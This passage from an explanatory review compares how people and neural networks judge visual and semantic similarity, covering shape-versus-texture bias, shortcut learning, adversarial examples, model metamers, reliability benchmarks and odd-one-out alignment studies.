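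Comparing people and networks on the same altered photographs is safer. The standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when the texture was reduced, while people lost about 2%. This network therefore depended on texture more than people did, even though texture was not its main cue. People recognised most of the photographs that were cut into 36 tiles, so they do not need an intact outline. CLIP came close to people on every alteration.

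Training data affects which cues a network uses. Burgert and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 design relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on satellite images. Both are reasonable, since colour helps doctors tell some skin lesions apart and a wheat field seen from above has no characteristic outline.

### What the ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested how well people could recognise the cues in the original images. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each image they saw. On average, people got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. They also agreed with each other less about the textures than the shapes. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the agreement score introduced earlier that works for many raters, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for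 texture.

This matters for the human score of 95.9%. Suppose a person has no preference and names whichever cue they recognise, tossing a coin when they recognise both. If recognising one cue is independent of recognising the other, the chances are as follows:

- The person recognises only the shape with probability 0.78 × 0.58, or about 0.45.
- They recognise only the texture with probability 0.22 × 0.42, or about 0.09.
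- They recognise both with probability 0.78 × 0.42, or about 0.33, and half of this goes to each cue.

The shape answers come to about 0.62 and the texture answers to about 0.26, so this unbiased person would have a shape bias of about 71%. That is well below 95.9%, so people probably do prefer shape, but much of the gap between 50% and 95.9% may come from textures they could not identify.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape-bias ratio. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%. So does a network that gets 80% and 20%, although it recognises each cue ten times as often. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture, even if it has not become better at recognising shape.

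The scoring also limits which labels count. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" is not on the list, its answer counts as "cat". On the cue-conflict images, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested named the correct shape 4% of the time and the correct texture 21% of the time when every label was available. Restricting the labels raised these figures to 20% for shape and 30% for texture.

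Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The shape images are white contours on a black background. A program makes the texture images by rearranging patches from inside the object, where no outline is visible. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

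For each image, Kim and colleagues note where the correct label ranks among all the labels in the network's output. They then average the reciprocals of these ranks:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rankᵢ

Here N is the number of images. If a network ranks the correct label first, second and fourth on three images, its sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. Each network gets one score for shape and another for texture, and its shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the two.

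By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 had almost equal sensitivities, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, although its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was only 22%. BagNet-9, a CNN whose units each cover a patch only nine pixels wide, had a sensitivity of 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. ResNet-50 therefore does not depend on texture the way BagNet-9 does.

A network's shape bias can rise even as it becomes less sensitive to shape. *Adversarial training* teaches a network with images that contain tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes. One strong version raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 74%, but lowered its sensitivity to shape from 0.56 to 0.43 and to texture from 0.57 to 0.50. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both cues, so networks can become more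 sensitive to one without becoming less sensitive to the other.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. No image contains two competing cues, and the shape and texture scores come from different classes, so its "preference" compares how well a network recognises outlines of clocks with how well it recognises patches of strawberry. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive classes, the results became mixed. They also judge a test partly by whether it confirms their expectations about training. For instance, they fault the method of Burgert and colleagues for not detecting the increase in shape preference they expected from shape-focused training. That expectation is plausible, but judging a test by it assumes part of what the test is supposed to find out. The two sensitivity scores are more informative than the preference calculated from them.

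### Recognising whole shapes

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks use the arrangement of an object's parts. The researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures in which both pictures consist of the same 16 square tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain exactly the same local patterns, so a network can tell them apart only by the arrangement.

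There were 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network scored a point only if it classified both pictures in a pair correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in 81 attempts. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, whose scores varied widely, with the best coming close to people. ResNet-50 scored 17%. Two *vision transformers*, which divide an image into patches and let distant patches influence one another, had similar accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on ImageNet labels scored 24% and the other, SigLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, scored 78%.

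A high shape bias did not guarantee a high anagram score. Training on repainted images, adversarial training and a method that keeps only a layer's strongest activations all raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all models, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

Doshi and colleagues also tested the second fault that Burgert and colleagues had described. They removed the texture from the background of the cue-conflict images and left the objects unchanged. Shape bias rose consistently across the models, by about as much as it had after training on repainted images. Because the networks had not changed, part of their original texture bias must have come from the backgrounds.

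Lu and colleagues also found that a network with a high shape bias can still be poor at recognizing whole shapes. They used scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape. The standard ResNet-50 identified 9% of the shapes. A version trained on repainted images, which had one of the highest shape biases by the original test, identified only 14%. Large vision-language models also did badly, even when prompted to look for the shape. GPT-4o identified 15%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21% and Llama 4 Scout 12%.

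These results seem to conflict with the high anagram scores of models that learned from captions, especially since CLIP, one such model, also identified only about 16% of the hidden shapes. But an anagram shows a single animal on a plain background, while a hidden shape is embedded in a scene that is itself easy to recognise. Some models may be able to use the arrangement of parts when the picture contains nothing else to recognise, but miss the shape when it does.

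### What survives of "texture bias"

People and networks use visual cues differently, and the difference is largest in older CNNs, but "texture bias" is a poor name for it. The standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues broke up local shapes and left the texture in place, and it was about equally sensitive to shape and texture when Kim and colleagues separated them. Its weakness is better described as relying on local detail, whether shape or texture, and making too little use of how the parts fit together. People can use the parts or their arrangement, depending on what the picture contains.

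Doshi and colleagues showed that this difference also affects cosine similarity. They measured it between a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles, and between two wolves made from different tiles. In ResNet-50, the wolf and the elephant had the more similar embeddings at every layer. In EVA-CLIP, a large vision transformer trained with captions, the same was true in the early layers, but by the later layers the two wolves were closer. In EVA-CLIP's last layers, sharing tiles no longer affected similarity.

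ResNet-50 ranks these pairs in the wrong order for grouping pictures by animal, and no similarity threshold can correct that. For finding pictures that reuse the same pieces, however, its order is better than the reverse.

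## Experiments with shortcuts, near-identical pairs and synthesised inputs

A network can rely on an object's surroundings as well as its shape and texture. If most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, the network can get the label right by detecting grass, and it may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call grass a *shortcut feature* in this case in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut feature helps a network do well on test data of the same kind as its training data but fails on data of a different kind.

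### Exposing a shortcut

Researchers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set. If cows stand on grass in both, the test can't reveal whether a network is relying on the grass. Geirhos and colleagues show this problem with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the locations changed, so it had learned location. Most people would go by shape, but nothing in the training images favours shape over the other two cues.

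A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals used the same kind of shortcut, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that appeared on the scan, which helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 scans each, and 80% of the first hospital's scans and 10% of the second's show pneumonia. A network that labelled every scan from the first hospital as pneumonia and every scan from the second as healthy would be right on 1,700 of the 2,000 scans, or 85%, without using any information about lungs.

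Language models take shortcuts too. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". When researchers removed such cues, its accuracy fell to chance. Other models did well on tests of inference, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, by detecting key words. A model could also count shared words in these tests, if sentences that share most of their words usually follow from one another in its training data. Such a model would wrongly judge that "The nurse thanked the driver" follows from "The driver thanked the nurse", because the two sentences share every word.

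Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets don't eliminate shortcuts. They also point out that animals use shortcuts. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to distinguish subtle differences in colour despite their poor colour vision, but the researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint.

Today's strongest models avoid many of the simpler traps. SimpleBench is a text benchmark of more than 200 questions, including some trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's team has since crossed out its statement that people beat every model. But a good score on trick questions only rules out the shortcuts that those questions test.

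### Changes that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often too small for people to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. People would call the original and altered pictures the same, so the error resembles a missed match. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these errors often come from real patterns in the data that people can't see, whereas many researchers had treated them as glitches.

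Their argument depends on two definitions. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of some feature in the input x. The feature is useful if, for some positive ρ,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after the worst alteration δ from a permitted set of small ones:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

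Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the label correctly, so a faint pattern that helps it do so is as useful as a tail or a pair of ears, even if a tiny change to the image can reverse that pattern.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training photographs imperceptibly so that an existing network assigned them to new classes. They then gave each photograph its new class as its label. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", so to a person the labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet:

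| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new network must have learned patterns from the alterations that also occur in ordinary photographs. The bottom row is the most convincing because every visible feature there pointed to a wrong class, so a network that learned from visible features would have done worse than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that when the classes were chosen at random, a little visible information may have leaked into the labels.

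A calculation with two features shows why a network might rely more on the one people can't see. Suppose cats average +1 and dogs −1 on a measure of ear shape, with a standard deviation of 1. On a faint pixel pattern, cats average +0.1 and dogs −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ear shape alone gives the right answer about 84% of the time, and the pattern alone about 98%. If the features vary independently, the best classifier multiplies each one by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives ear shape a weight of 1 and the pattern a weight of 40. It then adds the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive.

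| Picture | Ear shape | Pattern | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 1 | 0.1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Cat |
| Same cat, pattern reversed | 1 | −0.1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Dog |
| Same cat with a dog's ears | −1 | 0.1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | Cat |

Reversing the pattern flips the classifier's answer even though it changes the picture by only 0.2, while replacing the ears changes the picture by 2 and leaves the answer the same. The classifier's weights are correct for its task, but they imply a different measure of distance from the one a person would use. Ilyas and colleagues prove, for a simple model of this type with two bell-shaped clusters, that this mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable to small alterations. They conclude that adversarial examples are largely a human phenomenon, since people decided which alterations should count as small.

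Not every adversarial example uses a pattern in the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether pictures that fooled the original also changed the copies' answers. If so, the alteration had probably used a pattern in the data; otherwise, it had found a blind spot of the original network, which they call an *adversarial bug*. Very small alterations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly used patterns in the data.

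The two kinds of picture also respond differently to further changes. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary adversarial pictures kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while pictures designed to leave the copies unaffected returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. The distinction is probably one of degree, and it depends on the copies learning much the same features as the original, which may not hold for every design.

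### Changes that the network ignores

The cat with a dog's ears illustrates the opposite failure. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call it *excessive invariance*: the network's output stays the same although the input has changed in a way that matters for the task. If G is the output of the network or one of its layers, and o is the answer a person would give, then it occurs when two inputs x and x* satisfy

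G(x) = G(x*) but o(x) ≠ o(x*)

To find such pairs, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. Its last layer keeps all the information in the image, but the network chooses a label using only 1,000 of that layer's numbers, one for each ImageNet class. The researchers took these 1,000 numbers from one photograph and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to turn them into an image. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

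The network mislabelled 29.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, about as many as ResNet-18, a standard network, which mislabelled 30.4%. Jacobsen and colleagues also produced an approximate version of the effect in ResNet-152, which cannot be run backwards.

Comparing pictures by those 1,000 numbers would give a cosine similarity of 1 for two pictures with nothing visible in common. Since 1 is the highest possible score, any similarity threshold that rejected this false match would also reject every other pair. Comparing all the numbers in the last layer would distinguish the two pictures.

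Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label. If wheels are enough to identify cars in the training data, a network that detects wheels gains little by also checking for windows. More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. In one test, they trained a network to tell whether a point belonged to a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction.

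One proposed training method adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the numbers the first one doesn't use. Training the network to make this second classifier fail pushes information about the class into the numbers the first classifier does use. The method has been proven to work under certain assumptions about how the inputs change, including that the unused numbers do not become more informative.

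Training a network to resist small alterations can also make it miss changes that matter to people. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary networks to invariance-based examples, which are images altered so that people would label them differently but the network does not. If the alterations used in adversarial training are large enough to change the label people would give, the network learns to give both versions of the image the same label.

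### Model metamers

People also fail to register some differences. A pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are physically different but look identical, because they have the same effect on the colour receptors in the eye. Vision scientists call such pairs *metamers*. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for the equivalent in networks. A *model metamer* is an input synthesised so that a network represents it almost exactly as it represents a chosen natural input.

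Jacobsen and colleagues had deliberately combined two photographs that look different. Feather and colleagues started from noise instead, so nothing in their procedure favoured images that people would find different from the original:

1. They ran a photograph through the network and recorded its activations, the numbers that one layer outputs.
2. They started a new image as random noise.
3. They adjusted this image step by step, without changing the network, until its activations at that layer closely matched the photograph's.
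4. They accepted the image only if the match was far better than between two random photographs and the network gave it the same label as the original.

If two inputs produce the same response at one layer, they also do so at all later layers, but their responses at earlier layers can still differ. Researchers can therefore make metamers for each layer and find the layer at which people stop recognising them.

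Feather and colleagues asked participants to sort the images into 16 categories, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. They asked for the category rather than whether the metamer and the original looked identical, because people can notice many differences that don't matter for recognising an object. This makes the test easier for the network to pass.

For all ten standard vision networks, five of them trained on larger datasets, people recognised fewer metamers as the layers got later:

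| Layer matched | Appearance of the metamer | Recognition by people |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Close to the original photograph | Good for most networks |
| Late | Often like noise | Declining |
| Last | Often like noise | Near chance |

The networks recognised the metamers as easily as the original photographs. People's answers for the late-layer metamers had no detectable pattern, even in their mistakes. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results, and their late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

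Changing how the networks were trained made little difference. People could also barely recognise metamers from the last layers of contrastive networks, including SimCLR. The same was true for networks trained on repainted photographs, although that training makes networks rely more on shape. A network can therefore score as more human-like on cue-conflict images and still treat noise as the same as a photograph of a cat.

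Adversarial training made the metamers of every vision network tested more recognisable to people, while training with random alterations of the same size did not. This seems to contradict Jacobsen's finding that adversarial training increases excessive invariance, but Jacobsen searched for the worst cases within a small distance of an image, whereas Feather and colleagues started from noise, far from any photograph. Adversarial training could reduce the invariances that the noise procedure tends to find and still create new ones close to the training images.

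A network's resistance to adversarial alterations did not reliably predict how well people recognised its metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often. That version smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, which mainly improved recognition of metamers from the intermediate layers.

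Feather and colleagues showed late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 to 28 other networks, which generally could not classify them correctly either. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that other networks recognised tended to be the ones people recognised. Much of what each network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network. This limits what the agreement between models described earlier can show, because researchers measured it on natural images and captions. Two networks can order natural images similarly and still disagree about which other images are equivalent to those.

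People might also have peculiar invariances. An image that one person can't distinguish from a photograph of a cat might look like noise to everyone else. Researchers can't build such images by the same procedure because they lack full access to the activations in a person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and design reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, so a recognition system need not have them to the same degree. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that people have fewer. *MAME* describes a method that uses people's feedback to search for metamers, which may allow a more direct comparison.

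Passing the metamer test would prove little, because a system could pass without recognising anything. For example, a system that returned every image unchanged would pass easily, since its only metamers would be copies of the original.

### Whether constructed inputs matter

Some evidence suggests that a network's response to noise images optimised for it may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary photographs. Feather and colleagues found that networks with more recognisable metamers did no better on two benchmarks of unusual inputs, such as line drawings and silhouettes (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17, neither significant). Metamers show that images with nearby embeddings can differ in content, but not how often this causes false matches among ordinary photographs.

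The objection is weaker against adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures with apparently wrong labels, and the networks could then classify ordinary photographs, so those photographs must contain the same invisible patterns. Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs, however, reveal one network's blind spots rather than patterns it uses for ordinary pictures.

People can also sometimes see what the network detects. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance for most of them. Some of these images must therefore contain features that people can see but would not normally use to name the object.

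How much constructed inputs matter also depends on who supplies the network's inputs. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter has a reason to look for pictures that the filter misjudges, even if they are rare among ordinary pictures. Small changes that matter to people can also occur without anyone designing them for a particular network, as when someone alters a hateful meme to make it harmless.

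### Asking simple questions repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often current models fail on ordinary inputs, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

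The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model passes a family only if it answers each question correctly on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total.

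The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of questions on a single try and 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. When one success in four attempts was enough, the five best models solved every family, so they could solve them all, but not reliably.

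Part of this drop is expected, because Astra passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would pass only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It actually passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. In the rest, it answered every variant correctly, much as a person would expect of questions that are really the same.

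The score also combines two kinds of inconsistency. A model can fail a family because it is unreliable, for example if it answers the same question correctly three times and wrongly the fourth. It can also fail because it always answers the original correctly and always gets one variant wrong, which means it responds to a difference that people would ignore. Only the second kind is evidence that the model and people differ in which questions they treat as the same, and separating the two requires comparing scores for single questions with scores for families.

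The questions are also not a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues wanted to find failures, so they kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on everyday questions. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores. The 90.8% can't be compared with the 85.8%, which required 16 correct answers.

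Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. Images were included in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If all the perception errors came from those questions, an image question produced on average at least about twice as many errors as a text question. Mistakes about position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%.

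*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models had difficulty counting, on what seem to be harder questions. Counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall accuracy rose. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, eight models had all failed 461 of the 2,876 questions in each of three runs. The counting errors may be a milder form of excessive invariance. If a model's representation of a picture barely changes when someone adds a mug, the model can't count the mugs reliably. But neither benchmark measures representations, so the models might instead register the extra mug and then miscount.

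*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared how consistently people and models answered differently worded versions of the same question about values. People gave the same answer about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Some of the human variation may be carelessness, but people may also interpret the question differently when the wording changes. The benchmark therefore scores models by how closely they match human consistency, so a model that never changes its answer scores lower than one that sometimes does.

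## Comparing similarity judgments for images, words and sentences

Researchers measure how often people and networks disagree about ordinary things by giving both the same photographs, words or sentences and comparing their judgments. Synthesised inputs don't show how common such disagreement is, only that people and networks can disagree completely about what is the same.

### Odd-one-out judgments of photographs

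The largest collection of this kind uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. A participant sees three different objects and picks the odd one out. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the collection contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. It covers less than 1% of the about one billion possible triplets, mostly with one answer each.

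The third object affects the choice. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people group together as food when the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, they may group the milk with the wine instead. Each object appears with many others, so the answers show how similar two objects seem on average across contexts.

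A model's answer comes from the cosine similarities of its embeddings. Suppose the cosine is 0.45 for a knife and a candelabra, 0.35 for a table and the candelabra, and 0.30 for the knife and the table. The knife and the candelabra are the closest pair, so the model's odd one out is the table. The answer counts as correct if the person who saw the same three objects also picked the table.

People often disagree about triplets like this one, though few would hesitate over a cat, a dog and a candelabra. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) estimate that no model could match more than about 67.2% of the answers, based on 1,000 random triplets with 25 answers each.

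### What affected agreement in older networks

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran this test on a wide range of vision networks from 2022 or earlier. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was barely correlated with its agreement with people (0.099). Larger networks matched people's judgments no better than smaller ones did, and networks with different designs matched them about equally well if they had the same training. One likely reason is that ImageNet labels train a network to tell a beagle from a poodle, but don't indicate whether a beagle is more like a poodle or a teapot.

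The training objective mattered more. Versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their objective had substantially different scores. Among networks that learned without labels, SimCLR and another contrastive network agreed with people more than did three networks that used only positive pairs, although those three classified ImageNet photographs better. Training a network to push its representations of different images apart therefore seems to increase its agreement with people.

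Training data also had a large effect. The networks that generally matched people best had learned from images with captions or from a very large private collection of labelled images. On triplets where people's answers should be nearly unanimous, these networks made almost no errors, while ImageNet networks still made many. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection meant to bring networks closer to human perception, agreed with people less than ImageNet networks did. The pattern also varied by subject, with caption-trained networks doing well on animals but ranking among the worst on vehicles.

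Muttenthaler and colleagues then measured how much each network could improve with help from the human answers. They learned a matrix W that turns every embedding x into a new one, Wx, and used

similarity(i, j) = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ)

They chose the matrix W to make the network's choices match people's, then tested it on objects not used in the fitting. W is more flexible than Nosofsky's attention weights because it can mix the numbers in an embedding as well as stretch or shrink them.

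The best networks reached 60% to 61.5%, about four fifths of the way from guessing (33.3%) to the ceiling (67.2%). A statistical model fitted directly to people's answers reached about 64%, but it can't process new photographs. The fitted matrices also improved agreement on two other datasets, for which people had arranged photographs on a screen by similarity.

Networks trained on 400 million captioned images did about as well as those trained on 6.6 billion, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap. They suggested adding other kinds of supervision during training, as AligNet later did with human similarity judgments.

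### Which properties people and networks use

An agreement score does not show which properties determined the answers. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for those properties by treating a network as another participant. They used the embeddings of VGG-16, an older CNN trained on ImageNet, to simulate 20 million odd-one-out choices among photographs of the THINGS objects.

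They then fitted one compact embedding to the network's choices and another to people's. Every object got a score of zero or more on each dimension, and most scores were close to zero, so a dimension tended to pick out a recognisable group of objects. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, labelled each one as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related") or a mixture of the two.

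People relied mainly on semantic dimensions, while VGG-16 relied mainly on visual and mixed ones. Four other networks, including CLIP, also leaned towards visual properties. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, so training on captions seems to reduce the difference without removing it.

The similarity tables of people and VGG-16 correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched dimensions at up to 0.80. But Mahner and colleagues found that even well-matched dimensions could group different things. Some animals scored very low on the network's animal dimension, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Photographs of animals may often include cages, which would make a cage a shortcut feature like the grass behind a cow.

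In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network also chose the same odd one out, but based on different dimensions. Mahner and colleagues found this by removing one dimension at a time and recording how much the predicted choice changed. For example, given a strawberry, a tomato and a hammer, a person who judges by whether things are food and a network that judges by redness would both pick the hammer. They would disagree about a strawberry, a banana and a red ball, where the person would pick the ball and the network the banana.

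People's preference for semantic properties might have come from the instructions, which told them to focus on the object. To check this, Mahner and colleagues gave 300 triplets to two new groups, one told to focus on the object and the other on the whole image. The groups agreed with each other about as much as the members of the first group agreed among themselves.

The choice of triplets probably matters more. Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 are usually of different kinds, so people can often judge by category without looking closely. Telling apart photographs of two nearly identical chairs requires visual detail, and a system that looks for duplicates must handle many such pairs.

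### Closer agreement in vision-language models

Newer models can compare two pictures directly when prompted. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), for instance, includes a prompt with three photographs and instructions to ignore the backgrounds and pick the odd one out.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used this approach with 360 photographs of rocks. They asked several vision-language models to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For CLIP and ResNet-50, they used distances between embeddings instead. They used each set of similarities to place every rock in an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched that space to match eight human dimensions, such as lightness, grain size and shininess.

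They also used each space to predict how people had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. For this they used Nosofsky's model of categorisation, which assigns a rock to a category according to its total similarity to known examples. Similarity falls with distance d as exp(−cd), where c controls how quickly.

| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with human dimensions | Correlation for red-green hue | Variation in people's sorting explained |
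|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's sorting better than people's own ratings did. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the similarity space built from them contained a lot of noise. A model that rates every pair consistently avoids much of that noise, so the result doesn't mean GPT-4o's judgments are more human than people's.

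Qwen had the highest average correlation but predicted people's sorting much less well than Llama did. This is probably partly because the predictions in the table depend on how much each dimension counts, which the correlations ignore. When Sanders and colleagues fitted a weight to each dimension and added five dimensions that people had rated, every source explained between 84% and 93% of the variation, and Qwen came within three points of Llama.

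This is good evidence that vision-language models can share the dimensions people use, at least for rocks. It does not directly apply to systems that compare embeddings. A vision-language model takes both photographs as input at once, and a million photographs would make about 500 billion pairs. Embeddings make it practical to search a collection that large because a system computes only one per photograph.

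### When a flexible fit favours the wrong model

Rotating and stretching a model's space makes it match people somewhat better. When Sanders and colleagues started from ten dimensions for GPT-4o instead of eight, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80, so the more flexible fit recovered information about hue that the first fit had missed.

Such fits can hide differences between networks and people. In the earlier example of the elephant, the rock and the brown bear, a judge who gave more weight to "grey" picked the bear as the odd one out, while one who gave more weight to "animal" picked the rock. If the first judge is a network and the second is a person, and researchers fit the network's weights to the person's choices, the network will also pick the rock. It will then score the same as a network that had the person's weights from the start. A search engine that used the unfitted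 network would still treat the elephant and the rock as the closest pair.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how often this kind of fit leads researchers to the wrong model. Their method was to create data for which they knew the right answer:

1. They fitted 20 vision networks to the THINGS answers, using a full matrix W for each.
2. They picked one fitted network and used it to generate artificial odd-one-out answers.
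3. They fitted all 20 networks from scratch to these artificial answers and tested them on new images.
4. They checked whether the network that had generated the answers predicted them best.

The artificial answers had to be as inconsistent as people's, so the second step involved chance. For a triplet a, b and c, the network picked a as the odd one out with probability

P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

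where S is the similarity of a pair and T controls the randomness. With the similarities from the earlier example and T at 0.1, a network would pick the table about 63% of the time, the knife 23% and the candelabra 14%. Avitan and Golan adjusted T for each network until its answers were as predictable as people's.

Guessing would identify the network that generated the data 5% of the time. The method identified it in less than 20% of simulations with a few thousand triplets, less than half with 100,000, and less than 80% even with 4.2 million. One version of CLIP often ranked first when another network had generated the data.

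An embedding of 1,000 numbers gives W a million adjustable entries, so networks with longer embeddings might have had an unfair advantage. To test this, Avitan and Golan reduced every network's embedding to 500 numbers, but the results did not improve. The networks whose similarities had changed most when they were first fitted to people tended to be the hardest to identify.

Less flexible fits made the right network easier to identify but lowered the networks' accuracy at predicting people's choices. Researchers who choose a method only for its accuracy will therefore tend to choose one that is bad at telling models apart. The simulations were also easier than the real problem in one respect, because the right network was always among the candidates, whereas no existing network is likely to represent objects exactly as people do.

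The findings of Muttenthaler and colleagues about size, design and training objective largely hold despite this criticism, because they also appeared in the unfitted similarities. The scores of 60% to 61.5% after fitting show that the networks contain much of the information people use, but are weak evidence about which network is most like people.

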